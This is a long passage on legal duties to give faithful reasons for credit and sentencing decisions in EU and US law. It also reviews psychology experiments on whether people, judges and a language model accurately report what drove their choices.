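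The AI Act puts the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The developer must give the deployer enough information to interpret the output, but does not have to answer the person affected. Górski warns that when several companies build and run a system together, each may understand only its own part.

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses an applicant has to give the reasons even if it bought its score from another firm. According to Regulation B's official commentary, telling the applicant that the lender consulted a credit report does not count as giving a reason. A lender that can't get the reasons from its supplier therefore has a legal problem, so it has good reason to ask for them before signing a contract.

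### What must the explanation contain?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, part of the non-binding introductory text, but not in Article 22, which is binding. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which might mean only a general description of the system.

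Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took that narrow view in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They noted that legislators had considered a binding right but left it in the recital, and concluded that people had only a right to be told how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps someone use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. A general description of the system often won't help her use them.

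National courts mostly preferred general descriptions. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required companies to disclose only the weights a system gave to factors across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual. In Górski's example, a model gives half its weight to income overall, but one applicant's credit history decides her case.

The CJEU addressed the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had deemed her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

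The agency had told CK little more than her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had reached the score, and ruled against the agency. The agency still gave her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK had to sue again.

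The Vienna court that heard her new case suspected that the agency's information was wrong as well as incomplete. The score it had shown her was good, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who said that the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula that produced the score;
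- the value that she received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check that these were accurate, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had assessed her. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Giving her only the algorithm is not enough because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Helbing notes in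 *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that describing every step in the calculation would be insufficient for the same reason.

The CJEU suggested telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. CK might have learned, for instance, that the agency would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at a different address. The court said only that this could be appropriate, so companies may choose another method.

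The word "actually" makes this much closer to a demand for faithful reasons than the usual test for a human official's decision letter. A reason that would have supported the refusal but that the agency didn't use would not describe the procedure it applied. But the explanation must also be short and clear, which means leaving things out when the model is complicated. The ruling doesn't specify how much a company can omit before its account becomes inaccurate, so national courts will have to decide case by case, probably with experts like the one in Vienna.

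The Consumer Credit Directive uses similar language. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski complains that nobody knows exactly what "logic" means here, since it could be anything from the mere fact that a computer was involved to a set of equations. Because the wording resembles the GDPR's, he expects courts to look to GDPR rulings for guidance, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is now the obvious one.

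American credit law is more concrete. Under Regulation B, a lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and it cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or its internal standards. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". It also forbids the lender to leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and gives the age of a car as an example.

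These rules also apply when an employee judges a credit application without a scoring system. The reasons given must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. American credit law therefore requires something close to faithful reasons for both human and automated decisions. The requirement is slightly weaker for human decisions, because an employee can review a factor without being influenced by it.

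The American rules also have limits. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived there for too short a time. The commentary also lets lenders pick the principal reasons from a score by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either everyone who applied or people who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

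The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to newer models in two circulars. In May 2022, it said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders using a post hoc explanation, one produced after the decision by a separate method, had to be able to check its accuracy. In September 2023, the bureau warned lenders against picking the nearest match from its sample list of reasons. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of her spending should tell her which purchases counted against her, since "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

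The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed a clear warning to lenders, who may also infer from it how keen the bureau is to enforce the rule. It did not change ECOA, Regulation B or the official commentary, which already required accurate and specific reasons, and applicants can still sue under the Act.

### What can stay secret?

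Companies often say that a full explanation would give away a valuable model. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

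Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing, treats this as a practical matter for any firm that makes automated decisions, since it can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by saying that its model is confidential. Even if the applicant never sees the formula, she benefits because someone independent can compare the company's explanation with the model, which she could not do from a letter.

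An American court was much more tolerant of secrecy in a case with far more at stake. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

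Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not see how the program weighed them. Wisconsin judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence, and they must state other factors that independently support it. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including one that the developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

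The ruling depends on the difference between a decision that software makes and one that it assists. Because a judge sentenced Loomis, the judge's own reasons could justify the sentence without an explanation of the score. But reasons independent of the score don't show how much it influenced him. The judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that statement although it had no way to check it.

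Italian courts have been stricter with public bodies. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, heard complaints from teachers whom the education ministry's algorithm had assigned to jobs far from home. In judgment no. 2270 of 2019, it accepted that agencies can use algorithms to work more efficiently, but required them to make the rules behind the algorithm understandable to the people affected and open to full review by a judge. In judgment no. 8472 of the same year, it rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that firms that provide software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with that power.

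Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, connects these rulings to an Italian law of 1990 that opened up administrative procedures to the people they concern. On this view, an agency that switches to software keeps the duties it already had, so the reasoning behind its decision must remain identifiable. Similarly, Law 132 of 2025 allows agencies to use AI to support their decisions, but they must let people know how it works, and a human official remains responsible. In court, only judges may interpret the law, weigh evidence and decide cases.

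### One refusal under two legal systems

In the first case, the loan applicant lives in an EU country and applied in December 2026. Her low score came mostly from her postcode, but her loan officer blamed her credit card debt.

She doesn't need to prove that the decision was fully automated, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers any assessment that involved automated processing. The bank must explain the assessment because it carried it out. If the officer nearly always follows the score, she can also rely on the GDPR and ask for the procedure and principles the bank actually applied. A letter about her credit cards would then be inadequate because it leaves out the part of her data that mattered most. If the bank says the role of postcodes is a trade secret, it must show the details to the authority or a court. Article 86 of the AI Act adds nothing to her case.

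Now suppose she lives in Ohio. The same rules apply whether the officer or the software refused her. The bank generally must notify her of its decision within thirty days of receiving her completed application, and must either include the reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must include her postcode, because it was a principal one. But the bank could list just "postcode" and "credit card balances", without telling her that a different postcode would have changed the result or showing her the formula. Even the word "postcode" would be useful, since it might lead her to suspect race discrimination.

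In both places, she depends on the bank knowing why its system refused her and being honest about it. If the officer sincerely but mistakenly blames her cards, his letter breaks the rules, but she can't tell that from reading it. In Europe, she can turn to an authority that can demand to see the model. In Ohio, she would probably have to sue, and would need some reason to suspect the letter before going to that expense.

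### Should the law ask for a justification instead?

Górski thinks much of this effort goes into the wrong kind of account. He argues that courts should read the right to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive as a right to a justification, and he calls systems that can provide one "justifiable AI".

His practical argument is that technical explanations are designed by engineers for other engineers and suit that audience. In research he cites, including his own, lawyers saw passages of text that an explanation method had marked as important. Used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, they were unsure what to make of the passages. A borrower with no training would presumably do worse.

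He also compares a bank using a score to a judge using an expert. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge who follows one cannot justify a ruling just by saying the expert decided. By the same reasoning, a bank that chooses to rely on a score should have to tell a customer why the score justified refusing her, rather than point to its scoring system.

Finally, he relies on the wording of the directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. He takes this to mean that describing how the model works isn't enough. This reading has some support in practice. Górski credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification for an automated decision. In 2023, it fined a bank €300,000 after the bank refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit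 record, and answered his questions with general remarks about its scoring.

But the Berlin case can support a different conclusion. The customer needed to know what had counted against him, and a good argument from the bank's lending policy might not have told him. The applicant rejected because of her postcode could likewise get everything Górski asks for and still not know the reason.

In Górski's own example, an applicant refused because of her age gets her grounds for a discrimination complaint from a counterfactual explanation, one of the technical outputs he finds inadequate for consumers. A bank asked only to justify its refusal would have no reason to give her that explanation, so borrowers like her might lose their grounds for complaint.

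The problem may get worse if banks automate the justifications. Górski suggests that a language model could write them from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate. He acknowledges that such models can produce false information and that their justifications may only seem convincing. Rules about lending policy could catch a misquoted cap or a wrong income, but they would not catch a letter that stated both correctly and left out the postcode.

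He does not want to abolish technical explanations, and he is right that a borrower needs more than a list of factors. But his proposal works best as an addition to the duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A bank could tell the applicant which data affected her score, then argue that it was entitled to rely on them. If the data included her postcode, the bank would have to openly defend using it.

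## Testing whether people can report why they chose

American credit law requires a loan officer who turns down an applicant to name the factors he actually considered. How well an honest officer can do this depends on how much people know about their own decisions, and psychologists have disagreed about that for half a century.

Asking someone why she chose produces only her stated reasons. To judge whether they are faithful, a researcher needs something to compare them with. Psychologists have used three main designs to get it:

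- change a factor without telling people, check that it altered their choices, and see whether they mention it;
- let people choose, secretly swap the chosen item for the rejected one, and see whether they defend a choice they did not make;
- collect many choices from one person, calculate how much each factor counted in them, and compare the result with what she reports.

People were bad at explaining their choices in the famous early experiments and much better in a large recent one, partly because the conditions were easier.

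### Changing a factor without telling people

The standard example of people not knowing why they chose comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

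The four pairs were identical, so a difference in quality could not have caused this pattern. Nisbett and Wilson found it by accident, after they tried and failed to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the later items.

An experiment like this gives good evidence of what influenced a group, but not of which members were influenced. About a quarter of the 52 people would have picked the right-hand pair by chance, and nobody can tell them apart from the people who picked it because of its position.

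Nisbett and Wilson gave other examples, some from earlier research. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people said that it had helped and that the real one had not.

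People also blamed things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a documentary. More than half the students said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but they rated it no lower than students who had watched without the noise.

The example closest to an official decision is Nisbett and Nancy Bellows's study of a job application. Participants read a long file on a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, then rated her. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Comparing the versions showed how much each detail changed the ratings. Participants also estimated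 how each detail had affected their own ratings, and people who had not read a file guessed how such details would affect theirs.

The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they have no such relationship, and a negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| What readers rated | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
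|---|---|---|
| Her intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Her sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Her flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The exact figures are rough because there were only five details to compare, but the contrast is large. Readers knew what had shaped their ratings of her intelligence but had almost no idea what had shaped their other ratings. Their reports largely matched the outsiders' guesses, whether or not the reports were accurate, and the outsiders were just as accurate as the readers about intelligence.

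Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what usually affects such judgments, such as the belief that good grades suggest intelligence. On this account, a person who explains her choice works out what would plausibly have caused it, much as a stranger would, and her reasons are faithful only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that people's reports count as evidence of introspection, meaning knowledge of one's own mental processes that an outside observer does not have, only if they are more accurate than an observer's.

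They admitted several weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And the experiments did not show what people could report if told beforehand to watch their own thinking.

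In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers had exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions, in part because they measured awareness inadequately and overlooked other explanations for famous results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. People may be able to observe the process without observing what caused it. Suppose a shopper compared the pairs one by one, each new pair looked slightly better to her, and she picked the last. If she said she chose it because it looked best, she would be describing her thinking correctly, even though she wouldn't know why it looked best.

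This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help a refused applicant much. A loan officer might read a woman's application and think her unreliable because of her surname. "She seemed unreliable" may accurately describe what he thought. But a discrimination court would want to know why she seemed unreliable, and the stocking study suggests that he might sincerely deny that her name influenced him.

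### Swapping the chosen item

Nisbett and Wilson's results mostly concerned groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual gave reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

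People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported only afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time to choose and two dissimilar faces, people noticed at most 27% of swaps at the time. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Raters who did not know which reasons were for the wrong photograph found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons people gave for photographs they had really chosen. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might praise the other woman's dark hair. Other reasons fit the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the wrong photograph looked solemn.

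A reason that cites the wrong woman's hair cannot be faithful, but a listener who had not seen the swap could not tell. Detail and confidence are therefore poor evidence that a stated reason is faithful. However, the experiment does not show that people invent reasons for choices they really made. Johansson and colleagues raised that possibility as a radical reading of their results. Someone who has lost track of her choice has to make up a reason for it, but someone who remembers her choice may not have to.

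The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the rejected one to taste or smell and asked why they preferred it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In 2006, Moore and Haggard raised the obvious objection that people had noticed the swap and kept quiet. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) replied in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presenting choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they said no current research programme was pursuing. Johansson had told the BPS Research Digest that interviews confirmed that the effect was real and that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

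Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested the objection in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They ran two computer experiments, one with colour photographs and one with faces, and swapped eight of each person's choices. The 64 participants immediately reported 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked which pairs had been affected. Of the swaps they had not reported earlier, participants identified 83% of those involving photographs and 29% of those involving faces. Their pupils, which widen in surprise, also widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when they had not reported the swap at the time.

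Many who had stayed silent had thought at first that they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the photograph experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for the picture in front of them.

These results do not prove that the people in the 2005 experiment noticed more than they said. The Tübingen researchers used no sleight of hand, and a computer error is easier to suspect than a card trick. Their memory test was also imperfect, since people failed to pick out nearly half of the swapped faces they had reported a few minutes earlier. But *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) supports the social explanation, having found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter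 seemed less reliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also cites studies in which people noticed most swaps of things they knew or cared about. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate, for example, caught about 85%.

Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that people do not know their own minds, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on stated reasons. The eight people who explained choosing a picture they knew they had not chosen gave unfaithful reasons because the situation seemed to call for them. A loan officer who has to write a letter explaining a refusal that came from a scoring system is in a similar position.

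### Estimating how much each factor counted

Most official decisions involve weighing several facts. An attribute weight measures how strongly one feature of an option or applicant counts in a choice. A researcher can estimate a person's weights from enough of her choices, because the features that matter to her will consistently predict what she picks.

Psychologists were testing whether people could report how they made judgments before Nisbett and Wilson wrote. Some asked clinical psychologists to diagnose patients from personality test scores, and others asked stockbrokers to assess shares from figures such as growth potential. The researchers calculated how much weight each score or figure carried in these judgments, then compared the results with the weights the professionals said they had used. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971. They found serious discrepancies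 in every study that allowed a comparison and concluded that people had poor insight into how they weighed information.

Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all of the same studies had found at least some agreement, which was nearly the only evidence of accuracy they could find. They attributed it to training, since a stockbroker who has learned how much growth should count can repeat that without examining his own mind. To rule this out, they suggested also asking him how much weight a neighbouring stockbroker gives each factor. If those answers predicted his own choices as well as his answers about himself did, he had shown no special knowledge of himself.

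The early researchers also made a mistake about how people decide, according to Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They assumed that everyone weighs up all the features and adds them together. In that method, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is how well the option scores on a feature and each w is the weight of that feature. The person usually picks the option with the higher V, though not always, and the gap between the two values determines how likely she is to do so. But many people take shortcuts, such as looking only at size. Calculating a full set of graded weights for someone who never used them can make her look ignorant of her own choices when she isn't.

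Suppose a loan officer decides on many applications. A researcher calculates from his decisions how much weight he gave each factor, then asks him to report those weights and compares the two sets. A positive weight means the factor counted in an applicant's favour, and a negative weight means it counted against her.

| Factor | Fitted weight (from his decisions) | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
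| Income | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Years in current job | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Repayment record | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Existing debts | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Education | 0.0 | 0.2 |

To calculate the correlation, the researcher subtracts each column's average (0.26 and 0.34) from the numbers in it. She multiplies the two results in each row and adds up the products, which gives 0.538. She then adds up the squared differences in each column, which gives 0.772 and 0.412, and divides 0.538 by the square root of 0.772 × 0.412. The result is about 0.95, so the officer appears to know his own weights very well. But the correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers, so it would be exactly the same if he had halved every weight he reported.

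Suppose he also marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. If the researcher neither asks him about names nor includes them in her calculation, the correlation can still be 0.95. If foreign-sounding names are more common among applicants with short job histories, she may attribute some of the names' effect to job history.

Even with the name included, the overall correlation can be high when he misreports the name's weight. If its fitted weight is −0.8, making it his second most important factor, and he reports zero, the correlation over all six factors is still about 0.90. The researcher would have to look at the name's weight separately to see that he had missed, or hidden, the factor a discrimination court would ask about.

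### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States, recruited online to match the population in age, race and gender. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices, either between hypothetical rental homes or between real films. A table described the two options on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. People choosing films had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence.

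The participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute;
- counting every attribute they cared about equally;
- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and ignoring by how much.

These shortcuts combine into five methods, and a sixth method uses none of them. The researchers found which method and weights best fitted each person's choices. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. Only 40% of the real participants weighed everything up in the way earlier researchers had assumed.

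People were good at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between the weights they reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. Excluding them lowered the averages for homes to 0.75 and 0.82. Far fewer people relied on a single attribute when choosing films, and excluding them lowered that average to 0.52.

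They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Even after reading plain descriptions of the options, fewer than half got their whole method right (35% and 36% in the two studies of homes, and 47% for films). Guessing would have produced about 17%.

In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues tested whether people had worked out their weights from their own choices, as anyone else could. Each new participant watched the 100 choices of one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights and method. The original choosers were more accurate than the observers, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method.

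People passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set, against observers who had much more information than the outsiders in the job application study. This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that others cannot infer. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may not come from directly observing their own thinking. A chooser might instead remember that she has always hated small homes. The researchers think such memories are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers of a similar age or background to the chooser also did no better than other observers.

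The results also fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory better than the headline suggests. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people know some private facts, including what they were paying attention to and what they intended. Someone who decides to choose by size alone, and does so a hundred times, knows both. The film results are harder to reconcile with the theory, since most people there combined several attributes and still clearly beat the observers.

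Specialists had expected much worse. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. On average, the scientists predicted that 36% of people would name the right method, which was almost exactly correct.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An official who is sure she knows why she decides as she does may be right, but her certainty is weak evidence of it.

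Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, gives contrary evidence. Only 12.9% of its 471 participants ranked the factor that mattered most in their choices first, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine factors. But each person made just 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that estimating nine weights accurately took a large number of choices, so they used 100. Some of the mismatches in the thesis may therefore come from poor estimates of what influenced people's choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) compared reported and fitted weights in language models.

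### From homes to loan files

A loan officer, like a person choosing homes, compares cases on a handful of facts that he can name. If he pays attention, he can probably give a decent account of how much income and debt usually matter to him. That is a better account than people expect when they answer the demand for reasons by saying that most human explanations are rationalisation after the fact.

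But Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which Nisbett and Wilson had suggested might make their reports more accurate. They also made everyone wait seven seconds before each choice. An officer with forty files to clear by the evening gets neither the instruction nor the wait, and he is paying attention to the applicants rather than to how he decides.

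The tables of attributes helped as well. They showed people every relevant feature under a clear label, and the researchers later asked about the same nine labels. In a real file, an influence such as the applicant's handwriting, a photograph, or the file's place in the pile may have no label. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. They did not ask about position, the factor that nobody mentioned in the stocking study. They sensibly shuffled the order of the two options and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time, but as a result the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed the influence of position.

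People have little reason to lie about preferring a large kitchen, but they do have reasons to hide a preference for applicants of their own race, or to avoid finding out that they have one. Morris and colleagues name this as a possible obstacle to accuracy. An official who is asked how he decided can also recite the lending policy, which sounds respectable but is an accurate answer only if he followed it.

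The applicant also wants to know why her own case was decided as it was, whereas weights calculated from 100 choices describe a habit. People can describe their habits correctly but be wrong about a particular case. An officer may know that he usually cares most about income but not realise that he refused this applicant because her file reminded him of someone who had defaulted. The Dutch ruling that let companies disclose only a factor's general weight had the same weakness.

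Researchers could get closer to official decisions by combining two of the designs. They could give loan officers realistic files, randomly vary the applicant's name, income and debts, and then ask the officers how much each factor, including the name, had counted. For the name alone, they would compare the weight each officer reported with the weight fitted to that officer's decisions. An officer who marked down foreign-sounding names but reported a weight of zero might be lying or might not know, and the comparison could not distinguish the two. The applicant would at least learn that the officer's stated reasons were incomplete.

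## Testing whether judges' written reasons match what moved them

Judges have legal training and know that other people will read and criticise their opinions, so we might expect them to explain their decisions better than shoppers do. Researchers have tested them by much the same method, changing a detail that should make no legal difference and then comparing the rulings with the written reasons. In the best-known experiment, the rulings depended heavily on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but no judge mentioned it. Other experiments found weaker effects or none, so judges' written reasons probably match what moved them better in some kinds of case than in others.

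### One appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered version of a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting war crimes for supporting troops who attacked civilians. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes, a requirement that would have put the conviction in doubt.

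Each judge received the trial judgment, a statement of agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal ruling. Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied two things:

- the precedent: some judges received a ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured affirming the conviction, and others received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversing it;
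- the defendant: some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, and others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The study used a 2 × 2 design, in which two precedents and two defendants make four versions of the case. Each judge received one version at random, so a large difference between the groups is likely to come from the precedent or the defendant rather than from differences among the judges.

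Formalism and realism, the two theories of judging that Wasserstrom tried to reconcile, predict different results here. If formalism is right, judges decide by applying legal materials, so they should follow whichever precedent they received and treat the two men alike. If realism is right, judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, so they should be easier on Horvat. The law professors Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

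The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges affirmed the conviction, but the share who affirmed it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. They discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy.

Posner and Saran (2026) later compared the judges with a language model in *Judge AI*, which includes figures on how the judges ruled on each version of the case.

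| Share of judges who affirmed | Precedent favoured affirming | Precedent favoured reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 83% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 88% |

Almost all of the difference between the two men comes from judges whose precedent favoured affirming. Horvat also did much worse when the precedent favoured him, which neither theory predicts. The most likely explanation is chance, because only 31 judges took part (32 according to an earlier abstract of the paper). Each version had about eight judges, so one or two of them deciding differently would have changed that version's result substantially.

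For these percentages, Spamann and Klöhn also corrected the votes of three judges, who had written reasons for affirming the conviction and then voted to reverse it, to match their reasons. With the corrected data, Posner and Saran estimate the effect of the defendant at 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 61. The judges probably did respond to the defendant's character, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly.

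### Unaware or discreet

If the gap really was 45 points, at least 45% of the judges would have ruled differently on the other man. Those judges' reasons were unfaithful because they left out something that determined the result. The remaining judges may have given faithful reasons. As with the shoppers and the stockings, nobody can tell from one ruling which group a judge belongs to.

Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, takes the judges' silence as a sign that they were unaware of their bias. They may have been, but a judge who knew she pitied Horvat would also have had good reason to leave that out of her opinion, since the law didn't allow her to act on pity. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Only the unaware judge would meet Schwartzman's standard of sincerity, though both might write identical opinions.

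Posner and Saran suggest a more charitable reading, that a judge might have thought Horvat's remorse was evidence of his state of mind during the war, which would make it legally relevant. But no judge wrote that either, so the written reasons would still have omitted a factor that influenced the decision.

We can't fairly conclude that the judges ignored the law. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so they were free to reject it. They had 55 minutes, far too little time to read trial judgments that averaged about 164,000 words, and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The time limit may also explain why three rulings contradicted the reasons given for them.

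### The same appeal for students and a language model

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The students followed the precedent and treated the two defendants alike. They also went through the documents differently and wrote different reasons.

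Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. They ran each version 25 times, for 100 rulings in all, and asked for a one-paragraph rationale with each ruling. The first two rows of the table are regression estimates, which separate the effect of the precedent from that of the defendant.

| | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in affirmances when the precedent favoured reversing | +15 points | −32 points | −22 points |
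| Change in affirmances when the defendant was unsympathetic | +35 points | +1 point | −6 points |
| Reasons that cited precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Reasons that cited the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Reasons that discussed policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |

The judges' +15 and the model's −6 are too small to distinguish from chance. The judges also wrote less, averaging 93 words against 145 for GPT-4o and 163 for the students. Adjusting for length brings the judges' rate of citing precedent closer to the model's.

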